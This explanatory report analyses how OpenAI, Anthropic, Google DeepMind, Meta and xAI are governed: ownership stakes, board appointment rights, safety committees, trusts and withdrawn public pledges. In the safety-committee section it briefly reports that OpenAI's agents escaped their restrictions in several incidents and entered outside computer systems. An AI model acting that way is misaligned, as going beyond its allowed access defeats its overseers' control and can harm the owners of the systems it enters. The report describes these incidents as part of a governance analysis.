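In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A conventional public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a philanthropic body working on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October, for which she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Critics petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a May letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", but it dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control that same month.

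OpenAI completed the revised transaction on 28 October 2025. It called this a recapitalisation, because investors and employees exchanged their capped profit shares for ordinary stock in the new company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at the time, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%.

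The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. The incentive is probably weaker than this suggests, because the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, not on how early the company reaches it. But if the Foundation expects whichever company builds AGI first to win most of the market, it would still have a financial reason not to let OpenAI fall behind.

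The price of the deal was also controversial. Transformer reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, since it was giving up its claim to the enormous profits AGI might bring. OpenAI pointed to the warrant in response. Outsiders cannot check either position because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the warrant or of the old profit caps.

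### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation's Class N shares give it power over OpenAI Group's board and a veto over some of the company's decisions. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create most kinds of new stock whose holders can vote on directors.

Other stockholders can't appoint directors, but they can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain found this power in the company's certificate of incorporation. It would be very hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. Assuming one vote per share and the holdings of October 2025, the other stockholders had 74% of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would be needed if the Foundation opposed removal. Microsoft, with 27%, could then block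 it alone. The Foundation would also choose any replacement.

The larger weakness is that the Foundation's rights last only as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares. It would presumably have to give California 21 days' notice, since that requirement covers a change of control. Most of the people making the decision would also be directors of the company the Foundation is supposed to control.

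When OpenAI described its structure in June 2026, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". In July the Foundation announced that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), to the Foundation's board only. He and Kolter attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board as non-voting observers.

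If nobody has left in the meantime, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on OpenAI Group's board. A majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of the nine to join them to overrule the company. The nine have a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, and on most matters a duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests when they act for OpenAI Group. The memorandum deals with this conflict mainly by requiring them to take annual training from OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and from outside lawyers.

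### What the safety committee can do

Within the Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. Its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require changes or halt a release even if the model stays within the risk limits that OpenAI has set for itself.

The extent of this power is unclear. The memorandum with the California Attorney General gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but leaves the details to a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general but need not publish it. The memorandum also refers to a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the resolution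 too. The Foundation's board can reduce the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general in advance.

It is also unclear whether the committee has used its veto. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a report by the news site TechCrunch that the committee makes the final decision on models such as GPT-6 Astra. Before Christiano joined, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions in several incidents and got into outside computer systems. Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

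Despite its public silence, the committee may obtain changes in private, and managers who know it can stop a launch may fix problems before asking for approval. But a committee that approved everything would look the same from outside. Its resources are also a concern. Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors cannot effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts of their own.

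### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments, including the appointment rights and the committee's veto. Several of the other commitments are meant to keep Jennings and Bonta informed. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet it twice a year. When the Foundation gives notice of a major change, the attorney general can hire experts to examine it at the Foundation's expense.

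Each attorney general also wanted a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, who would stay off OpenAI Group's board. The deadline was October 2026, one year after the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation needs two such directors in total, and with Christiano it has them. California's stricter wording requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, this requires someone who was a director in October 2025 to leave OpenAI Group's board, and Christiano was not a director then. The Foundation did not claim that his appointment meets the condition. Bonta may well accept it anyway, because a newcomer with no history on the company's board serves the condition's purpose at least as well.

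The table compares the old structure with the new one, using Not For Private Gain's analysis and OpenAI's own account. Some of that account comes from *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board chair's announcement of the restructuring.

| Outcome | Feature | 2019–2025 | Since October 2025 | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Independent majority on the board | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI Group's board decides who is independent | Every Foundation director except Altman is independent (June 2026) |
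| Weakened | Nonprofit control | Over any business decision | Over the choice of directors and over safety and security decisions | The Foundation still controls OpenAI Group |
| Weakened | Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions only | Mission and commercial success advance together |
| Narrower, but more regular | Attorneys general's oversight | Over everything the nonprofit controlled | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions | Taylor says the changes made after talks with them improved OpenAI |
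| Removed | Nonprofit governance of AGI | AGI reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No mention |
| Removed | Caps on investors' profits | Nonprofit entitled to everything above the caps | No caps; nonprofit has a warrant | All stockholders own the same kind of stock |
| Increased | Nonprofit's ordinary stake | About 2% (reported) | 26% | The Foundation could become the largest long-term beneficiary |

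Limiting the mission's priority to safety and security matters may prove the most important change. Not For Private Gain objects that the mission does not come first in lobbying. If OpenAI Group lobbied against a safety law, its directors could treat the lobbying as an ordinary business decision and weigh the law's cost to stockholders. The Foundation could still replace the directors afterwards.

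### Are the guardians too weak or too strong?

Most critics of OpenAI fear that the nonprofit will give way to commercial pressure. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law School paper, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn instead that the mission's guardians may overreach, harming both investors and the mission. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people decide how much of the profit to sacrifice. The risk is named after the ice cream maker, whose independent directors lost a similar fight with its owner, Unilever.

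Jesse Fried, a professor who wrote the paper with doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, told Gioino that November 2023 fits this pattern. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. He is still there, but the directors who cared about safety have left, as have leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried concludes that the attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it. The paper also notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave guardians any such power in the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

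The outcome was certainly bad for the directors' aims, but it is harder to show that their action caused all of it. OpenAI was already growing into a large commercial business, and safety researchers, including Anthropic's founders, had previously left over its direction. Fried's account also oversimplifies the board. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and was still a director in June 2026. According to Сизов, Christiano, who joined after the paper appeared, has written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

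Fried argues that the 2025 restructuring did not solve the problem, because the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Fried is mostly right about removal, since investors still can't dismiss the Foundation's directors and would need an overwhelming vote to remove OpenAI Group's. The argument is less convincing about the directors' powers, because the old board could make any business decision in the name of the mission, while the Foundation's veto covers only safety and security. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure, in which a large enough majority of investors can end the guardians' power.

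The paper's worry is compatible with the usual fear of commercial drift, although Governance Intelligence contrasts the two. Fried expects the present directors not to do "anything crazy" in the near term, which is close to what Weissman complains about. They differ on whether a quiet board is good. Fried is thinking of later directors, who may be less friendly to management, and he thinks a governance arrangement has to work over decades. The same possibility would reassure somebody who worries mainly about catastrophic AI, because the Foundation's power could matter again under different people.

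OpenAI's position, which predates the paper, is that the restructuring preserves what Taylor called "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". This doesn't answer Fried's objection to how much power the guardians have.

### The planned stock market listing

Fried expects the structure to come under pressure when OpenAI sells shares to the public. He told Gioino that if investors offer a low price because of the Foundation's powers, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

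OpenAI has not reached that point. It announced its confidential IPO filing on 8 June 2026 but said it had not made a final decision on timing, according to Wehner. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at $852 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July appointments to a possible listing in 2027. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that by late October the plans were on hold and Altman had called a 2026 listing "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety.

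The October 2025 conditions appear intact. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described Christiano's appointment as building on them, and the memorandum with the California Attorney General ends only if both sides agree in writing.

A listing could weaken the Foundation's position even if nobody changed the conditions. Selling new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company but not change its Class N appointment rights. If its stake fell from 26% to 15%, for example, the other stockholders could remove a director with about 78% of their own votes instead of 90%. The Foundation could still name the replacement, but stockholders who disliked its choice could try to remove that director too, up to the yearly limit of a third of the board.

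## How does Anthropic's trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lets a body with a public purpose choose most of its board. At Anthropic this is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns one special share, rather than a nonprofit parent. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's arrangements from the inside, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

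The trust's position has changed a lot since then. Directors it chose became a majority of the board in April 2026, and Anthropic created new kinds of voting shares before its stock began trading on 19 November.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic planned a body like the trust almost from the start. The documents for its 2021 funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company reworked the legal structure with outside lawyers and looked for members.

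Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who had no part in it. Customers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public can't. Anthropic reasoned that a board that answers only to stockholders serves the public worse as these effects grow, and that AI's effects could be larger than any before. It said that profit and public benefit usually align in daily business, where it did not expect the trustees to interfere. It wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events. For example, the trust could make sure that managers had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by foreign states, even if that let a competitor launch first.

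The trust is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance legally required of any PBC. This duty is weaker than a duty to put safety first and, as written, weaker than OpenAI Group's rule for safety questions.

The trust is designed to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* says they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can influence the choice but does not have the final say. Trustees own no Anthropic stock and draw no salary from the company.

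The trust's Class T share also entitles the trustees to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic did not describe this as a right to veto those actions. Trustees who objected could advise against an action or replace directors, but the board would still make the decision.

Anthropic gave the trust its power over the board in stages, based on the time passed and the money the company had raised. The trust would be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it wanted time to correct an untested arrangement. It also thought a young company often works best when few people have a say in running it.

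### The five classes of share

The listing placed the trust's share alongside four other classes. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* puts the offering at $81.3 billion and the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, so the public bought around 5% of the company. Anthropic told these buyers that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

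| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits | How it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share | Yes | Not convertible |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; a Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
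| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing Class T directors | No | Has its own conditions for amendment |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No | Anthropic takes it back some time after fewer than three founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of special matters | No | Expires with Class F |

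Because an independent trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating and governance committee, the body that ordinarily proposes directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to give a seat on the committee to one of its founders, Daniela Amodei, who is its president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

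### Three directors or four?

Press reports disagree about how many of the seven directors the trust elects. Some say four, while others say three, with a seventh director whose appointment also needs a committee's consent. Most likely both describe the same board, on which the trust can fill three seats alone and needs the committee's consent to fill a fourth. Class T directors hold a majority of the seats, which on a board of seven means four, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, calls one of those four "trickier" than the rest.

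Some of the confusion may come from different counts of the directors chosen by the trust. By April 2026 Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with three: Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But it also said that the trust's choices now made up a majority of the board. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) points out that this implies a fourth, whom Anthropic had not identified. The other four directors were the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell seems the most likely to have been chosen by the trust.

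The consent requirement matters because three directors are not a majority on a board of seven. If the fourth Class T seat falls vacant and the committee rejects everyone the trust proposes, the board will have three directors whom the trust chose alone and three whom the stockholders elected. The trust's three could block a proposal, but to pass one, such as a motion to dismiss the chief executive, they would need the vote of at least one stockholder-elected director. If the committee is the nominating committee, Daniela Amodei would have a say in whether the trust gets its majority.

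### An ordinary vote in numbers

Stockholders elect the other three directors and vote on general proposals. Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member, though he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

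Suppose two candidates compete for one of the three seats. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its Class F share, and a majority normally decides. If four founders back the first candidate, Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the vote for that candidate. The first candidate then wins even if the other three founders and every other Class A holder vote their Class A shares for the second, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%.

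Four people can therefore outvote everyone else in an ordinary contest, but no founder can do it alone. The founders' personal holdings were also almost equal at the end of September 2026, at between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares each, including some stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when the founders fail to reach a majority. The Class F vote then generally splits in the same proportion as the votes Class A holders cast, provided enough of them take part, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders support it by 60% to 40%. The Class F share's 50.1 points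 divide into about 30 for and 20 against, so the overall result is also 60% to 40%.

### Overriding the trust

The four founders who can win an ordinary vote cannot remove the trust's directors, because generally only the holder of the Class T share can elect or remove them. Removing those directors against the trustees' wishes would require changing or ending the trust's powers.

Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders overrule the trust. The required majority rose as the trust's power grew, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections with experience and thought the stakes would rise. The threshold reported before the listing was 85%, which meant that stockholders with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block an attempt to overrule the trust.

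The 85% figure does not apply to the listed company, which has a different electorate. Libnanews notes that the conditions for amending the Class T arrangement are separate from the rules for the Class F share. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

Class E gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 20,000 shares would have about twice the votes of one who has pledged 10,000, however many shares each keeps. Class E has no vote on ordinary questions, such as who fills one of the three general seats.

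Outside investors' power to protect the trust depends on who votes. Had Anthropic applied an 85% threshold to the general vote, the founders would have started with 50.1% and needed another 34.9 points from Class A, which carries the other 49.9%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, so holders of just over 30% of those shares could have protected the trust, and many of those holders would have been outside investors. If the founders can turn to the employees instead, outside investors lose much of that power.

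Four founders might not be enough to start the process, because Founder LLC requires more than a simple majority of its members for some decisions, and ending an independent check on the company may well be one of them. The share of employee votes they need is just as important. A popular chief executive could probably win a bare majority, but a modest number of dissenting staff could stop him if the threshold is close to the old 85%.

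Anthropic says it allows an override because the trust is an experiment and it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Trustees choose their own successors, so a group that became incompetent or eccentric could stay in place for decades. Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because he sees the override as protecting investors from bad trustees. If the founders and employees now control the override, investors have less protection than he assumes.

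The obvious objection is that an override weakens the trust when it matters, because those who hold the override are most likely to use it after the trustees have refused them something important. Before the listing, critics could raise this objection about the large investors, but it now applies better to the founders. On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement urging people to reject what it sees as Anthropic's attempt to accumulate power in the name of the greater good. Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, was among the signatories, according to Mint.

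The founders are unlikely to end the trust just for money. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reports, and the Class E votes belong mostly to employees who have made pledges of their own. A sincere disagreement about the mission seems a more plausible reason. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones. The founders could honestly believe that humanity is better off if Anthropic stays ahead, and conclude that trustees who want to slow this work are endangering the mission. The charitable pledges would not prevent this. The trust therefore looks well protected against outside investors, but not against founders and employees acting together.

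Israel's 2023 assurance is now only partly right. Four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei, just as four directors dismissed Altman. But OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before they got Altman back, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders could vote to strip the trust of its powers and then, presumably, elect a board that would reinstate Amodei. A dismissal that the staff opposed would therefore be even less likely to last at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

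### When the founders leave

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote as founders depart, and only the remaining founders decide how to vote it, so control becomes more concentrated over time. A majority is four people when there are seven founders and three when there are five. If the same rule applies throughout, two people could direct the share once only three founders are left.

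If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins. The arrangement then ends, about a year and a half after the number first fell below three, and Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the three directors that the trust does not choose. The seven directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, in three groups of similar size, so investors who wanted to replace all three of theirs might have to win elections in two or three different years. Most large American companies have given up staggered terms, once popular as a defence against hostile takeovers, and now elect all their directors every year.

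When Class F expires, Class E expires with it, so the coalition of founders and employees that can now overrule the trust would disappear, while the trust would keep its Class T seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after the date at which Anthropic anticipates "the singularity", a runaway acceleration in AI progress. If he is right about both, the trust will be strongest only after the company has made the decisions for which it created the trust.

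Anthropic has also planned for losing the trust. The Standard reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But that person could choose most of the directors who interpret those provisions.

### What the trust has done

The trust's main power is to elect directors, but it was slow to do so, and seats it could have filled stayed vacant for long periods. Hastings joined the board in May 2025, two years after Anthropic created the Class T share. Narasimhan, whose appointment gave the trust its majority on the board, joined on 14 April 2026. R&D World describes that majority as a threshold in Anthropic's founding documents that the trust had "not fully exercised until now".

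Because of the delay, directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. The trust could have had more directors on the board by then, but nobody can say whether they would have changed the decision.

The trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left in January 2026, the same month that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined. In April the trust had only three trustees. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that on 21 October Anthropic announced the appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard.

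Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a Fortune report. It names the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Bernanke. With two of the five seats vacant, those three were the only trustees before Stubbs, so Cuéllar had evidently left within nine months of joining. The trust therefore had four trustees and one empty seat as the listing approached. Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains.

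Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. They reportedly did so on the limited rollout of Claude Mythos, a 2026 model. This is the trust's closest known involvement in a decision about a particular model. It is hard to know how much the advice mattered, because the company may already have been planning to limit the rollout. Anthropic could still have released the model if the trustees had advised against any release.

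Management has welcomed the trust's choices. Daniela Amodei publicly praised Hastings, Narasimhan, Cuéllar and Stubbs when they joined the board or the trust. Shah said the trust picked Hastings for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). These reasons are sensible, but any large technology company might have given them. The trust may agree with management because it thinks management is right, but it has not yet shown how it would act if it disagreed.

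### Does it know enough about AI safety?

Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Two of the original trustees had closer ties to AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments.

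None of the four trustees in October 2026 specialises in AI safety, though Anthropic's prospectus still lists it first among the kinds of expertise that trustees are supposed to bring. Shah comes from global health, Fontaine from national security and Bernanke from economics. Stubbs has the most relevant scientific background. He has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that relies on AI, since models can answer the same question differently, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology.

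The gap would matter less if the trust appointed specialists to the board. Neither member of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan or Liddell, has worked on the behaviour of AI models. Narasimhan's experience is still useful, because he has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines and vaccines in an industry where regulators demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale.

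Choosing trustees from outside AI research has some advantages. The trustees don't approve models or set strategy, and experienced outsiders may be better than researchers at judging whether an executive is honest or a board is doing its job. AI safety specialists are also a small group with many ties to the companies they would oversee. But the trust exists for extreme events, and the main question in one may well be technical, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would do so after release. Trustees who can't assess the evidence themselves would have to rely on Anthropic's account of it or find outside experts quickly.

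## What binds Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have nothing like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a conventional Delaware corporation. Meta is also a conventional Delaware corporation, and xAI belongs to SpaceX. Conventional corporations usually have certificates of incorporation that allow any lawful business, and their directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders who wanted safety to come before profit would have to elect directors who agreed with them. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two founders hold most of the votes.

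That leaves the promises these companies make in public. Google made the most specific ones and later withdrew them.

### The uses Google ruled out

Google wrote its AI Principles while staff were protesting against Project Maven, a programme under which it had developed AI for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month.

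In June Google published seven principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It added a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them;
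- tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- projects with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" left it unclear how the pledge applied to general-purpose tools. For example, a system that sorts drone footage injures nobody by itself, but an officer can use it to choose a target. The pledge clearly ruled out an autonomous gun, whatever its benefits.

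Google called its AI Principles a "technology ethics charter" in its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* and said it had published them partly to hold itself accountable. On 4 February 2025 it replaced them with three broad principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

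Two of the four entries survive in weaker form in Google's *AI Principles*. Weighing benefits against risks is now a general standard, under which Google develops AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Conflict with international law and human rights used to be grounds for refusing a project, but now Google's oversight and due diligence should "align" with them, among other things. Google did not replace the entries on weapons and surveillance. The new wording was still current on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*.

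Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post that also covered its yearly progress report. The post cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. It did not mention that Google had removed the list. Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter to Pichai in which the signatories wrote that Google was "seemingly reversing a key promise".

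On the same day that Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, it added a section to its Frontier Safety Framework on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. The revision was therefore not a general retreat from safety commitments. But the framework covers a model's capabilities rather than its intended use, so a model that passes every test in it can still be used in a weapon.

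Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental point had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over Google's military work, rejects this in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, arguing that a principle has to be settled beforehand so that nobody can reason their way around it when the benefits look large. The 2018 text did include the test Hassabis describes, but its exclusions for weapons and surveillance applied regardless of how benefits compared with harms. Google removed those exclusions.

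Google may still apply some of its old restraint internally. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, but Google told the government that it lacked resources. If the review was the real reason, Google still turns down some weapons work. Outsiders can't rely on this, because Google neither published the rule it applied nor cited it as the reason for withdrawing.

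### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to avoid depending on Google's goodwill. When Google bought the British laboratory in 2014, DeepMind had other options, since Facebook also wanted it. Efrati (2014) reported the sale and the creation of an ethics board in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Turner writes that Google also promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes.

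Details of the ethics board emerged five years later. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* cites a magazine profile reporting that the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale, and that it gave the board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created. A person familiar with the deal told the magazine that the arrangement had solid legal backing. Neither company said who sat on the board, and the profile cited only a rumour that it included DeepMind's three founders.

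Google's other experiments with ethical review were more open but did not last. In April 2019 it cancelled an external AI advisory council after criticism of some of the council's members. That month it was disbanding a panel that had reviewed DeepMind's work with Britain's National Health Service since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Panel members had reportedly questioned how much information they received, how much force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

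DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One proposal was for a structure like a nonprofit's, because they argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google refused, citing its investment, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that an internal council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Journal did not report what had happened to the earlier ethics board. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

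DeepMind's bargaining position probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. Before the sale, it could have refused Google's offer. By 2019, Google owned it and covered its £477 million loss for the year. The agreement on AGI was also weak because both parties had the same owner once the sale closed. OpenAI's nonprofit has its own weaknesses, but it holds shares that the company can't cancel at will.

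### Meta's founder control

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, is also its controlling stockholder. He owns roughly 13% of the company, almost all of it in Class B shares with ten votes each, while public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each. Out of every 100 shares, his 13 carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry 87, so he has about 60% of the votes. Outside stockholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but he can defeat the proposal alone. He could also replace any director who tried to stop him from releasing a model.

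Anthropic's founders have a majority in ordinary votes similar to Zuckerberg's at Meta, but they don't choose most of the board. Zuckerberg's votes count in the election of every Meta director. As a stockholder, he has no stated public purpose to serve, and Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust.

Meta has no charter on AI, and its mission statement is about human connection. The nearest thing to a statement of principles is a series of texts by Zuckerberg, beginning with his letter in the 2012 prospectus, in which he told investors that he had built Facebook to accomplish a social mission. In July 2025 he published an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, on giving everyone a highly capable AI of their own. It sets out his intentions but, like his promises about open models, binds him to very little. Meta's annual proxy statement, which securities law requires, is more dependable but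 covers only voting power, directors' pay and stockholder proposals.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 contains the most definite commitments. In it, Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out certain catastrophic attacks, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled them. Meta itself decides whether a model has reached either threshold.

### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

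xAI did start with a special legal status. Musk set it up in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's rough equivalent of a PBC. Nevada requires such a company to pursue a general public benefit, meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. Directors must consider employees, customers and the community as well as stockholders, and the company must report each year on its performance against an outside standard. Stockholders and directors can go to court over a failure, but the public can't.

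In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, about fourteen months after its founding. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. xAI had not announced the change.

xAI then merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Musk runs it and holds most of its votes. As xAI's owner, it can rewrite xAI's certificate or appoint new directors whenever it likes. xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe, does not restrict it in practice, since hardly any product or customer would conflict with it.

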